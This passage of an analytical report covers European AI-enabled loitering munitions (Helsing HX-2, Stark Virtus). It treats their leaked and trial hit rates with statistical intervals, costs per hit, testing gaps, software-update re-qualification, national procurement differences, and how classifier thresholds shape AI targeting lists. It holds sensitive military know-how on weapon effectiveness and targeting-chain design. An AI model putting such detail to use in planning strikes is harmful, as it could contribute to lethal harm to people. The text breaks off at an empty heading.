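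The other leak was a Ukrainian document sent to the German ministry, which recorded five hits in 14 deployments, according to Militarnyi, citing the German newspaper Die Welt. POLITICO saw the same figures, in an article reposted as ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026). Most of the failures came from technical faults rather than Russian defences, above all unstable video and weak target acquisition. The leaked figures do not show whether the 14 deployments included failed launches. If they did not, multiplying the two leaked rates would mean that only about 9% of the drones soldiers put on the catapult hit anything.

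Helsing disputes the launch figure and said it did not know of the presentation. It said Ukraine had flown only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s at the front, too few to support any conclusion about their hit rate. It also said the unit had asked for more than 1,000 further drones after the tests.

A German defence ministry spokeswoman said that the ministry's management had not reviewed or approved the leaked presentation. That leaves open whether its numbers are right. She added that test series exist so that companies can try their systems under various conditions.

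Later reports are more favourable to Helsing but contain few numbers. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk described the HX-2 as fast, agile and hard to shoot down. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, October 2026) reported rising demand from Ukrainian units, which can choose their own drones. Helsing's earlier model, the HF-1, also started badly but later hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk, according to a sergeant there. When DW asked at the end of April 2026 for the HX-2's current hit rate, Helsing did not answer.

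The best-documented test-range result comes from the US Army, which tried the HX-2 at Pabradė in Lithuania during Project Flytrap, a counter-drone exercise. The drone flew 17 times under jamming, hitting its target 15 times and narrowly missing twice, according to Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*. Axios first reported the figures in June 2026, and Helsing confirmed them to UNITED24 Media.

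### What 52 attempts can show

A drone's true hit rate is the share of targets it would hit over a very large number of flights under the same conditions. A small trial gives only a rough estimate of that rate.

If the October 2025 Virtus had a true hit rate of 50%, the chance of four misses in a row would be 1 in 16, or about 6%. That is unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a rate near 50%. At a true rate of 70%, four misses in a row would happen less than 1% of the time, so it is safe to discard that rate.

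The same reasoning applies to five hits in 14. A drone with a true hit rate of 16% would score five or more about 6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 61% would score five or fewer about 5% of the time. Rates outside that range fit the result even less well, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 61%. The table gives a range like this for each trial, calculated at the usual 95% level with a formula called the Wilson interval.

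| Trial | Tester | Drone | Hits | True rates that fit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munster, October 2025 | Bundeswehr | HX-2 | 17 of 17 | 82–100% | Kohanets and Frolova |
| Munster, October 2025 | Bundeswehr | Virtus | 0 of 2 | 0–66% | Kohanets and Frolova |
| Kenya, October 2025 | British Army | Virtus | 0 of 2 | 0–66% | Resilience Media |
| Both Virtus trials together | | Virtus | 0 of 4 | 0–49% | |
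| Eastern Ukraine, 2025 | Ukrainian forces | HX-2 | 5 of 14 | 16–61% | Militarnyi, ECCI |
| Pabradė, reported June 2026 | US Army | HX-2 | 15 of 17 | 66–97% | Großwald |

Helsing is therefore right that 14 flights are too few to estimate a hit rate precisely. But chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap between the results in Ukraine and on the ranges, because even the most favourable reading of the Ukrainian result, 61%, is below the least favourable reading of either range result. The conditions, the crews or the drones must have differed, and probably all three did.

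The intervals also assume that the flights' results are independent of one another. If the same battery fault brought down several of Stark's drones, the four misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The uncertainty is then larger than the table suggests, and fixing that fault could change the hit rate substantially.

The Munster result does not prove Breuer's figure for the HX-2, because a drone with a true hit rate of 90% would hit 17 out of 17 about one time in six. It would take 29 hits in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90%. According to POLITICO, Germany's first order is worth €267.7 million for 4,350 HX-2s with simulators and other equipment, or about €61,500 per drone. At that price, 29 drones would cost about €1.8 million, less than 1% of the order.

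### What a 25% hit rate means for stocks and costs

The Bundeswehr apparently expects a hit rate far below 90% in war. It plans for an effective hit rate of at least 25% under combat conditions, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026). This figure is unrelated to the 25% of launches that succeeded in Ukraine.

The Ukrainian data behind the scandal showed five hits in 14, or 36%, which is better than the 25% minimum the army plans for. But the army may have set that minimum low because of those flights. Two officials had told POLITICO that the ministry was taking the Ukrainian data into account, and hartpunkt reported the 25% in September 2026, months after the leaks.

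At a 25% hit rate, an army needs four drones per hit on average. The table shows the effect on Helsing's first order, at €61,500 per drone.

| Hit rate | Basis | Drones per hit | Cost per hit | Hits from 4,350 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Breuer's figure for recent tests | 1.1 | €68,000 | 3,900 |
| 36% | Result in Ukraine | 2.8 | €172,000 | 1,550 |
| 25% | Bundeswehr's planning minimum | 4 | €246,000 | 1,090 |
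| 16% | Low end of the range for Ukraine | 6.3 | €385,000 | 700 |

Four drones per hit is an average, so a commander who sends four at one tank still has a 32% chance that all of them miss. To be about 90% sure of at least one hit, the commander has to send eight, which together cost almost half a million euros. That can still be a good trade for a modern tank or an air-defence radar, but it is a poor one for a truck. The Ukrainian crew that DW visited hit a truck on its next mission.

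A €2,100 Ukrainian drone that can reach the same target costs less than €246,000 per hit if it succeeds more than about 0.9% of the time.

To destroy the same number of targets, a planner who assumes 25% should order about 3.6 times as many drones as one who assumes 90%. At the lower rate, the €1 billion allowed under the Bundestag's spending cap would destroy far fewer targets than the range results suggest.

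### What the live-warhead trials established

Most of the trials above tested whether a drone reaches its target. Live-warhead trials, which the Bundeswehr calls "hot strikes", test whether the drone hits a given target reliably and whether its warhead detonates properly and has the intended effect, according to CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), which reprints a Bundeswehr press text. An anti-tank warhead may fail to penetrate if it goes off too early or at the wrong angle, so a drone can hit a tank and still leave it working.

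Much of the firing took place at WTD 91, the Bundeswehr's technical centre for weapons and ammunition in Meppen, whose range covers about 200 square kilometres. The Virtus finished its tests at the end of August 2026 and the HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The Bundeswehr's text places both tests in the week of 9 November, which probably merges the two campaigns. It doesn't give the number of shots or hits, so outsiders can't calculate an interval like those above or tell whether a pass was based on three good shots or thirty.

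Stark had already tested a live warhead with its partner TDW in Bavaria, but its announcement described use against reactive armour as something for the future (Stark, 2025). Reactive armour, which Russian tanks commonly carry, consists of explosive blocks on the outside of a tank that disrupt an incoming warhead. A Bundeswehr photograph from the 2026 trials shows a Virtus diving at a Leopard 1, a German tank from the 1960s. Destroying one is evidence that the warhead works, but weaker evidence that it would stop a Russian tank built decades later.

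Still, the trials removed a serious doubt. The Bundeswehr requires them before soldiers can start training with the weapons, and considers them an important part of qualification. Other parts of qualification, which cover how the drone flies and how its components work together, were still running in November. hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition Systeme mittlerer Reichweite* (2026) had reported on 2 October that the overall testing of both drones was close to completion.

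### What a range leaves out

**Interception.** The biggest difference between the Meppen tests and a war is that an enemy tries to shoot the drones down. Hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's general staff that its forces stopped 7,225 of 7,947 Russian drones of the Lancet and Molniya types, or 91%, in the week to 4 November 2026. Armies tend to overstate such successes, and the HX-2 may be harder to stop than a Lancet. But if Russian defences stopped the same share, a drone that never missed in tests would hit its target about 9% of the time, far below the Bundeswehr's planning minimum.

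The US Army's trial included jamming, and 15 hits in 17 flights is a good result under those conditions. But testers can only use the kinds of jamming they expect from an enemy. Helsing told DW in 2026 that it was still adapting the HX-2 to new countermeasures, and the crew's commander said that the drone, like most others, was vulnerable to them.

The crew that DW visited had considered wind, rain and cloud when choosing the day. The motor failed at the first launch. The second launch succeeded, but then the sky clouded over, the pilot had trouble navigating, and the crew aborted the flight. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with a stored map needs to see the ground. Trials on clear days therefore overstate what an army can do with such drones in Lithuania in November, so test reports should state the weather for every flight.

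A classifier may mistake a dummy tank made of wood or rubber for a real one. A drone that succeeds on a test range by hitting a tank-shaped object could therefore be wasted on a decoy in war. A Ukrainian commander told DW that the HX-2's AI could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed. A second drone may then hit the wreck unless the pilot or a reconnaissance drone detects the damage.

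**Unfamiliar targets.** A model learns from examples and may do badly with a vehicle that is under netting, on an unusual chassis or half hidden by trees. Trials have become more demanding. After a first series in the Altmark in December 2025, the Bundeswehr engaged stationary and moving targets at Ohrdruf, according to Spartanat (2026). In November 2026 the German brigade in Lithuania used loitering munitions for the first time in an exercise with two opposing sides, according to the Bundeswehr's *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026). *German army chief watches drones from Helsing company that supplies weapons* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that Helsing's drones hit tanks there while the head of the army, Christian Freuding, watched. An opposing side that hides and moves is a better test than a parked tank, but the reports include no hit counts.

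**Civilian objects.** A hit rate does not measure how often the software would mark a tractor, a school bus or an ambulance as a target. Measuring that takes a separate test on objects the drone should leave alone, and because such errors should be rare, it needs many more cases than a hit-rate test. If the software makes no mistakes in 100 cases, its true error rate could still be about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error. An army can run this test without live warheads by recording video from the drone's camera over ordinary towns and farmland and running the software on the recordings. The operator's approval before a strike is a further safeguard, but its value depends on how much the operator can see and how long they have to decide.

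### Why an update can void a result

Test results for one version of a drone may not apply to another. In Ukraine the HX-2 flew without some of its planned AI. POLITICO could not establish whether Germany was buying that version or a more advanced one, and Helsing declined to explain the differences, citing confidentiality clauses. Stark's spokesperson said that the Virtus in Ukraine follows a different concept from the German and British versions. The poor results in Ukraine may therefore not show how the German drones will perform, and a good result at Meppen may not show how well the version that the brigade in Lithuania has in 2028 will work.

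Engineers can't test a retrained model the way they test a replaced bolt, by checking only the bolt and the parts around it. A model that has learned to recognise tanks through smoke may have become slightly worse at telling a tank from a combine harvester. New software can also make a warhead trial out of date. If the software aims at a different part of the tank, the drone strikes at an angle the trial didn't cover.

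Repeating the entire qualification after each update would defeat the purpose of the innovation clauses in the German contracts. A workable procedure would match the amount of testing to the change:

1. The supplier labels every software version, and the testers record which one flew. Without this, nobody can say later what a result refers to.
2. The test centre replays a fixed library of recorded flights through the old and the new software and compares the mistakes. This costs almost nothing per run. It needs recordings that the supplier has never seen, because otherwise the supplier could train the model on the exam.
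3. The supplier's simulator predicts the results of a set of new flights before anybody flies them. If the predictions are right, the testers can trust the simulator with more of the work.
4. Crews fly the new version on the range, against jamming and in bad weather.
5. If the angle, the speed or the fuse settings have changed, the test centre fires live warheads again.

The number of flights in the fourth step matters, because a short re-test easily misses a decline. If an update cut the hit rate from 95% to 80%, the worse version would still score ten hits out of ten in about one re-test in nine. It would score thirty out of thirty in only about one in 800.

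This only works if the contract gives the army access to software versions, flight data and documentation. Goussac and Boulanin call contracting a critical opportunity because the contract settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for failures. Germany also needs to link its innovation clauses to its right to withdraw, so that an update that makes the drone worse counts against the supplier just as a failed first test would.

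### Who checks the AI, and for whom?

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a general directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and human responsibility, into duties for the people who develop, buy and use such systems. Teams have to consider risks from the first statement of need through testing to use, and senior officers answer for responsible AI in their part of the organisation. The directive governs the process but sets no error rate that every target classifier must meet, so project teams still have to decide how many mistakes are too many.

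The ministry's pilot AI Model Arena is meant to let it compare suppliers' models before it buys. A common test would address one weakness of the drone trials, in which the HX-2 and the Virtus flew different numbers of times and in different versions. But it would be better suited to software that works on stored images than to drones, whose models also have to cope with vibration, bad light and a failing video link. Computer tests could weed out weak models cheaply, but they can't replace test flights.

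NATO and the EU offer a buyer less. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 calls for shared testing of AI across the alliance, but the allies still qualify their own weapons. The EU's AI Act does not cover military systems, and the European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI in defence is not binding. In Germany, the technical centres that qualify the whole weapon are the natural place to test its AI. The Bundeswehr's press text on the Meppen trials covers flight, accuracy and the effect of the warhead, but does not mention AI.

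Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test protocols. Start-ups could then design for a known standard instead of guessing. Some thresholds would have to stay secret because an enemy could use them to design decoys, but the number of flights and the method of counting would reveal little.

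Some trials were more independent of the supplier than others. Stark and TDW ran their December 2025 firing themselves, so it was a company demonstration. The staff at Meppen work for the buyer and have no stake in Helsing or Stark, but their ministry has promised an operational brigade by 2027 and a failure would embarrass it. The British and American armies were further removed from the German contracts. Ukrainian soldiers have the strongest reason to be honest because their lives depend on the result, but Helsing's staff took part in their tests and the figures came out only through leaks.

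The German ministry has to report to parliament before it can buy more of these drones. Those reports could give each trial's software version, number of flights, number of hits and conditions, in a restricted annex if necessary. Members of the budget committee could then check whether "more than 90%" is based on ten flights or three hundred.

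## How do Britain, France, Poland and the Baltic states buy differently?

Germany has concentrated its drone effort on loitering munitions and tests each model at length before ordering it in series. Other European governments face the same enemy, but they have different coasts, factories and budgets and have made different choices.

| | Main purchases | Suppliers | Speed | Stated limit on autonomy |
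|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Naval drones, surveillance drones, some cheap attack drones | UK-based firms, often selling foreign designs | About five months for small drones, until 2029 or 2030 for large ones | "Context-appropriate human involvement", under review |
| France | Drones and AI within a seven-year military plan | French companies where possible | Programme fixed to 2030 | No fully autonomous lethal weapons |
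| Poland | Mostly armour, artillery and ammunition, plus counter-drone batteries | Polish, South Korean, American, Turkish | 62 contracts signed by the end of May 2026 | NATO's common principles |
| Baltic states | Air defence and counter-drone systems | Local start-ups, larger European firms | Lithuania's army division due by 2030 | NATO's common principles |

### Britain spends most at sea

Britain's Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, made a shift to autonomy an immediate priority. The government promised to double investment in autonomous technology by adding £2 billion before the end of the parliament, which implies a total of about £4 billion.

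The detailed plan took another year. John Healey, the defence secretary, resigned on 12 June 2026 because he thought its funding fell well short of what the armed forces needed. His successor, Dan Jarvis, published the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) on 30 June. The ministry will spend over £5 billion on autonomous systems in the four years to spring 2030, or about 1.7% of its £298 billion budget. The programmes with a stated price add up to about £4.8 billion.

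| Programme | Four-year budget |
|---|---|
| Uncrewed ships and submarines, and a warship to control them | at least £1.3 billion |
| Mine-hunting drones, bought with France | £1.1 billion |
| Cheap expendable drones and weapons for soldiers and commandos | £400 million |
| Surveillance drones (Project Corvus) | £310 million |
| Uncrewed Systems Centre | £310 million |
| Jet drones that fly with fighters | £300 million |
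| Drones for aircraft carriers | almost £250 million |
| Seabed systems | £230 million |
| Armed drones that fly with Apache helicopters (Project Nyx) | £220 million |
| Long-range one-way attack drones | at least £210 million |
| Ground vehicles | £150 million |
| Small drones launched from aircraft | £50 million |

The government called this its largest ever investment in drones, but about 60% of the priced total is for the navy. This makes sense for an island whose ministry worries about Russian submarines in the North Atlantic and sabotage of undersea cables. The cheap weapons most associated with Ukraine get £610 million, an eighth of the total. Britain plans to spend more, over £750 million, on short-range protection against enemy drones. Much of this field is still experimental. In July 2026 the ministry gave three small British firms a total of £3.16 million to develop and test low-cost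 interceptors (Singsit, 2026, *UK awards contracts to SMEs for new low-cost drone interceptors*).

In September 2026 Tekever, a Portuguese company with British factories, won a contract worth up to £400 million to supply the army with the AR5, a surveillance drone that Ukraine already uses. The first order is for six, and the number may rise to 24 by 2029, according to the Ministry of Defence's *New 'spy' drones to give Army greater powers on the battlefield* (2026). The army is also getting 1,025 small drones under a separate £16 million deal with three UK-based companies.

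Only 245 of those 1,025 come from a British drone maker, Evolve Dynamics. Another 670 are Skydio X10s, an American model that a company in Surrey supplies, and the remaining 110 are training drones from a partnership with the French start-up Harmattan AI. The ministry wants to "buy British by default" in priority sectors, and says that 94% of the value of its major contracts since July 2024 went to UK-based firms. That figure is a poor guide to where the technology comes from if resellers count as UK-based. The ministry has promised to publish a definition of a British company, and much of the policy's effect will depend on that definition.

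Britain can move quickly when the product already exists. In November 2026 it announced a £25 million package for its troops in Estonia, including hundreds of one-way attack drones and small drones that a pilot steers by video, as well as jammers, camouflage and light vehicles. The 4th Light Brigade should have all of it by April 2027, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Army buys hundreds more drones and electronic warfare kit* (2026). By contrast, the armed drones that will accompany Apaches and the first demonstrator of a jet drone are due by 2030.

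These numbers are small compared with the 150,000 drones Britain pledged to Ukraine in June 2026 as part of a £752 million aid package (Singsit, 2026, *UK to supply Ukraine with 150,000 drones in $996m aid package*). The pledge is almost 150 times the army's order for small drones, and would last Ukraine about three weeks at the rate it uses drones.

Britain is paying for ways to test and replace drones as well as for stocks of them. The Uncrewed Systems Centre, which opened in Swindon in June 2026, will set common standards, data formats and methods of assurance, and work on the rules for flying. The army will also open its 2,700 km² training area at Suffield in Canada to drone trials. Suffield may be one of the more useful items in the plan, because startups have so little room to fly armed drones in Europe that Stark and Helsing went to Kenya.

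The plan's AI spending is much less clear. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, counts over £5 billion for military AI on top of the drone money, but the plan's dedicated AI programmes come to £300 million. The higher figure presumably includes general digital spending, such as networks and cloud storage, which AI needs but the ministry would have to buy anyway. A third of the £300 million is for Taskforce RAID, which reports directly to the head of the armed forces and works in sprints of six to nine months on problems such as controlling swarms.

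The budget for the whole programme is also tighter than the headline figure suggests. Janes' *UK DIP 2026* (2026) calculates that British defence spending will grow by about 9% after inflation over the period, no faster than in recent years. Britain's leadership has also changed again since June, with Andy Burnham replacing Keir Starmer as prime minister and Wes Streeting replacing Jarvis.

### France plans by law

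France sets its military spending further ahead, by law. The military planning law that parliament passed in 2023 provides €413 billion for 2024 to 2030, including about €5 billion for drones, or 1.2% of the total, which is close to Britain's share. French companies therefore know roughly what the state intends to spend over seven years. The British plan sets minimum sums for each domain from 2030 to 2035 but leaves some money unallocated so that the ministry can buy technology that does not exist yet.

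The British approach looks better for drones. French legislators set their priorities before either army in Ukraine was using fibre-optic drones in significant numbers. The government can adjust the programme, and parliament votes on the money every year, but a fixed plan suits submarines much better than drones, which change every few months.

The French defence ministry has one body, the Ministerial Agency for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (AMIAD), to supervise and coordinate its AI projects, according to *Europe’s Tech Challenge*, a paper from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS. Britain divides the same work among a taskforce, a programme for decision-support software and a Defence AI Centre. A single agency should more easily stop two services from paying for the same model, while a taskforce with its own budget can get a prototype to soldiers sooner.

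France prefers national suppliers because its own industry can build fighter jets, nuclear submarines and missiles, and successive governments have treated the ability to do so without foreign permission as part of national independence. This preference extends to AI. The Paris company Comand AI sells Prevail, a software suite for military commanders, and the AI developer Mistral has a partnership with Helsing, according to Oxford Analytica. That partnership and the French trials of Helsing's HX-2 show that the preference is not absolute.

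The preference causes problems when France needs partners. In June 2026 France, Germany and Spain abandoned the Future Combat Air System, a joint fighter that was meant to fly with drones. ICDS blames disagreements between governments and between the main companies, Dassault of France and the multinational Airbus. Yet France and Britain are buying mine-hunting drones together, so joint purchases can work when the product matters less to national prestige.

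In 2021, the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could act outside any human chain of command, but accepted weapons that make some decisions by themselves within limits set by a commander. An HX-2 with its approval step would clearly pass this test, and a version without that step might too.

### Poland buys from almost everyone

Poland is the largest borrower under SAFE. Its €43.7 billion was 29% of the total the Commission first allocated. Other governments have since taken less than they were allocated, so Poland's share is now about a third of what the EU has committed.

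Poland buys from a wider range of suppliers than any other state in this comparison. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it ordered tanks, howitzers and light combat aircraft from South Korea, and tanks, helicopters and rocket launchers from the United States. South Korea delivered the first tanks in December 2022, four months after the contract, when European factories had nothing comparable to offer. Poland bought its first armed drones, Bayraktar TB2s, from Turkey under a 2021 contract. The Polish company WB Group makes the country's loitering munition, the Warmate, which Ukrainian soldiers have used in combat.

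SAFE has shifted Polish spending back towards domestic suppliers, because its limit on foreign parts makes Korean and American weapons hard to finance. The contracts Poland signed alone before the May deadline went to its own industry and were largely for conventional equipment.

Poland sped up its drone defences after around 20 Russian drones entered its airspace in September 2025. NATO fighters shot some of them down with missiles that cost many times more than the drones. A week later the Polish and Ukrainian defence ministers agreed to cooperate on drone warfare. In January 2026 Poland ordered SAN, a counter-drone system that combines guns, missiles, interceptor drones and jammers, from a group that includes the state arms company PGZ and Norway's Kongsberg. The order is worth about PLN 15 billion (€3.5 billion), around three times the maximum value of Germany's contract for net-carrying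 interceptors.

### The Baltic states and their border

Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania each spend 4% of GDP or more on defence, ICDS reports. But the three Baltic economies are small, and borrowing can only partly make up for that. Lithuania's SAFE loan of almost €6.4 billion comes to about €2,200 per inhabitant, compared with about €1,200 in Poland and €220 in France. Estonia and Latvia could not take additional loans because they had reached the EU's debt limits, according to Bertuzzi.

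The three Baltic governments' most urgent problem is drones that cross the border in peacetime. In 2026 one entered Lithuanian airspace and forced the president and prime minister to take shelter. Latvia's government fell after responding late to another. Officials suspected that these drones were Ukrainian and that Russian jamming had pushed them off course. Defending against such drones requires detecting a small, low-flying object early, identifying whose it is, and bringing it down without hurting anyone below, and attack drones like Germany's don't help with any of these tasks.

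Baltic companies have specialised in small air-defence weapons. The Estonian start-up Frankenburg Technologies, founded in 2024, has developed the Mark 1, an anti-drone missile that uses AI and is meant to be far cheaper than existing ones. In May 2025 Latvia's Origin Robotics presented BLAZE, an autonomous interceptor drone for fast targets. Neither country could build a full air-defence industry, but a company with modest capital can develop a small missile or drone. The Baltic states buy larger systems together, as Estonia and Latvia did in 2023 when they ordered IRIS-T air-defence missiles from the German manufacturer Diehl.

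The Baltic states also rely on allies who bring their own weapons. The German brigade in Lithuania will be the first to receive the HX-2 and the Virtus, and the British drones ordered in November are for Estonia. Much of western Europe's new drone stock is heading for the Baltic region, though the Baltic states did not choose or pay for it.

### A shared bank for weapons

The Netherlands did not apply for a SAFE loan. Instead, in March 2026 it joined Britain and Finland in proposing a Multilateral Defence Mechanism, an international financial institution that would combine its members' orders, lend them money for joint purchases, and buy and store weapons on their behalf. Britain has set aside an initial £400 million for it.

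SAFE, the EU's defence loan scheme, lends money and leaves the buying to governments. The new body could also buy equipment itself, and it would be open to countries outside the EU. Shared stocks suit shells and missiles better than complete drones, which go out of date just as quickly when countries store them jointly. For drones, the body could order parts that change slowly or pay for spare factory capacity.

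### Does distance from Russia explain the differences?

Geography explains much of the difference. The states that border Russia or its ally Belarus spend the largest shares of their GDP and borrow the most per person. Whom they buy from depends on industry. France buys from its own full arms industry, Poland bought abroad what it could not get at home in time, and the Baltic states concentrate on a few niche products. How they buy depends partly on law. Britain cannot borrow from SAFE, debt rules held back Estonia and Latvia, and Poland made full use of the limited period in which states could buy alone.

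Poland fits this explanation poorly. It has bought mainly tanks, howitzers and ammunition, although as the largest state on NATO's eastern border, with the most EU money, it might have been expected to copy Ukraine most closely. One reason is that Poland is preparing to stop an invasion at its border, which takes heavy forces that can hold ground, while Ukraine turned to drones partly because it lacked such forces. Another is that the SAFE deadline favoured products that Polish factories could already make. Distance seems to predict how much and how urgently a state spends, but not what it buys.

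Distance from Russia explains even less about governments' positions on autonomous weapons. Britain has been the most open about reconsidering whether machines should choose targets, although Poland and the Baltic states are closer to Russia. British policy since 2022, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In mid-2026 some officials wanted to make that involvement optional, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said he always wanted a human in the loop but that "you must have the ability to take the human out" when required.

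A minister's remark does not change policy, and Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) notes that other NATO countries are debating the same question. Still, two things may explain Britain's strong interest. It works closely with Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between drone and operator, so its officials know the practical drawbacks of a strict approval rule. It is also short of soldiers. The House of Lords Library notes a long decline in trained personnel, and a small army gains more than a large one from weapons that need fewer operators.

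Poland and the Baltic states are at least politically bound by NATO's principles for responsible AI. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, these call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The wording is loose enough to cover both current British policy and the one some British officials prefer.

### What joint EU drone projects have delivered

Joint EU work on drones had produced far more plans than equipment by late 2026. Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), the main framework for cooperation between member states' forces, generated 83 projects of all kinds between 2018 and 2025, and governments had completed eight of them, ICDS reports. The drone-related ones include ground robots that Estonia's Milrem Robotics is developing with partners in other countries. These projects are useful for developing equipment, but they do not provide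 border defences.

In May 2024 the Baltic states, Poland, Finland and Norway announced a "drone wall", a chain of sensors and counter-drone systems along their borders. The Commission took up the idea after the incursion into Poland and renamed it the European Drone Defence Initiative. In October 2025 the Commission set targets of an initial capability by the end of 2026 and the full system by the end of 2027.

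Funding has lagged behind the target. The joint drone project the Commission proposed under EDIP in July must share €325 million with four other projects, or about €65 million each if split equally. Britain plans to spend more than ten times as much on short-range drone defence. A project that was still a proposal in July can hardly have put sensors on the border by December, so any initial capability this year must consist mainly of equipment that governments bought for themselves.

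National differences in buying create a practical problem for drone defence. Poland is building SAN, Germany is buying interceptors that carry nets, and the Baltic states have their own start-ups. A drone that crosses a border will pass between systems from different suppliers, and somebody has to hand over its track in seconds. A Commission official told Bertuzzi that governments "do not want to be told how to spend their defence budget", but national purchases are already falling short of the integrated system that drone defence needs. The most useful thing the EU could fund now may be a common data format, which costs little and leaves each government free to choose its own interceptors.

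## Who controls the software that finds targets?

A common data format would let a Polish radar send a drone's track to a German interceptor, but it would not give either army the right to change the software that classified the object as a hostile drone. That right comes from contracts, and European governments have signed very different ones.

### From sensor to strike

Armies call the sequence from spotting something to striking it a targeting chain, or "kill chain". With AI decision-support software it runs roughly like this:

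1. **Sensors.** Drones, radars, satellites and soldiers report what they see, each with its own format and its own error in position.
2. **Data fusion.** Software works out which reports concern the same object. A radar track and a drone picture 80 metres apart may show one lorry or two.
3. **Object detection.** A classifier labels things in the images as a tank, a rocket launcher or a lorry, and attaches a confidence score.
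4. **Ranking.** The software orders the list, for example by how dangerous a target is and how soon it will move.
5. **Proposal.** An officer sees the list and accepts a target, rejects it or asks for another look.
6. **Weapon assignment.** Software or staff match the target with a weapon that is in range, in stock and strong enough.
7. **Damage assessment.** Somebody checks whether the strike worked and updates the list.

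Real systems don't always follow this order. A drone with a good onboard computer detects objects before anyone combines its data with other reports, so it can send a short message instead of video, which reduces radio traffic.

Companies offer software for most of the chain, but that is weak evidence that soldiers use it. The German sensor maker Hensoldt says its MDOcore software correlates data from different platforms and ranks threats, which are steps 2 and 4. In September 2025 Helsing agreed to connect its Altra software to SitaWare, the command system of the Danish company Systematic, so that fewer operators could direct more drones (Rozouvan, *DSEI 2025*, 2025). Helsing presented a more ambitious product, Clarity, in Berlin on 11 November 2026. *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (hartpunkt, 2026) describes it as a platform of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step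 tasks by themselves, for detecting and assigning targets. That would cover steps 3 to 6.

Detection is the most automated step in the weapons Europe has bought. A human still approves each strike by the German loitering munitions, but may not really weigh the proposal. Automated damage assessment is less advanced, and the HX-2 has had trouble with targets that were already destroyed.

Suppliers sell this software mainly on speed. "Seconds replace minutes," says Sven Heursch, Hensoldt's chief digital officer, about defence against drone swarms and hypersonic weapons. That is plausible for a gun a few kilometres from its target. Saving minutes matters less in a long-range strike, because an HX-2 at top speed takes 27 minutes to cover its stated range of 100 km. Cutting the decision from five minutes to ten seconds would shorten the whole strike by about 15%, and a lorry doing 40 km/h could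 still drive 18 km during the flight. Britain hopes to cut hours to minutes, and savings that large have to come from shortening the wait before launch, when one headquarters has the report and another has the weapon.

### The settings that decide what counts as a target

Somebody has to choose how high a classifier's confidence score must be for an object to go on the officer's list, and this choice has large effects when real targets are rare.

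Suppose drones film 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are tanks. With a low threshold, the software finds 90% of the tanks and mistakes 2% of the other vehicles for tanks. The officer gets a list of 18 real tanks and about 20 false ones, so more than half of the list is wrong, even though the software classified about 98% of the vehicles correctly. With a higher threshold, it might find 70% of the tanks and mistake 0.2% of the other vehicles for tanks. The list then has 14 real tanks and about two false ones, but the software misses six tanks instead of two.

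Fusion can help a lot. If a second sensor with the same error rates as the first (low-threshold) setting must agree before an object reaches the list, about 16 real tanks remain and, on average, fewer than one false one. This assumes that the two sensors err independently, which is probably not true of two cameras looking at the same tractor under the same netting.

The right threshold for flagging a target depends on where the army is fighting. An army might accept a long, unreliable list of targets for a stretch of front that civilians left years ago, but using the same list near a town would be reckless. A commander and a legal adviser should make that decision. If the supplier has fixed the threshold inside a program that the army cannot open, the supplier has made the decision for them, perhaps without knowing where the army would fight. The same applies to the rules that rank targets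 and the library of vehicles that the classifier has learned.

Step 6 adds a commercial problem, because Helsing sells both the HX-2 drone and, now, software that assigns targets. Software that chooses weapons could unintentionally favour its maker's own drone because the developers had better data on it. The army can check for this by replaying past cases and comparing the software's choices with those of army staff, if the contract lets it see how the software made its choices.

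### Who has bought what

In the best-known purchase, NATO's communications agency bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir in March 2025. It was bought for Allied Command Operations, which is responsible for all the alliance's operations. Maven grew out of a project that the US defence department began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. It now puts data from many sources on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff plan what to do about them. NATO did not publish the price, but said the purchase took six months from stating the requirement, which is very quick for the alliance.

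Britain is assembling its digital targeting web from several companies' products. In May 2025 the government announced more than £1 billion for the web, which is due in 2027. The army's contribution, Project Asgard, links sensors, decision-support software and attack drones, and soldiers tried it on an exercise in Estonia that month. The ministry can replace one supplier without starting again, but it also has to make the products work together, a job Palantir does for NATO.

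Germany is paying for several parts of its targeting software separately. The Bundestag's budget committee has funded Uranos, a network of air and ground sensors that uses AI to support tactical reconnaissance, according to Defense Mirror's *Germany Clears New Assault Rifles, F-35 Missiles, Drones, Heavy Transport Procurement*. Uranos covers the early steps of targeting on land. Germany's larger software project is for air combat, and the government has been clearer about who will own that software.

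### How Germany came to own an operating system

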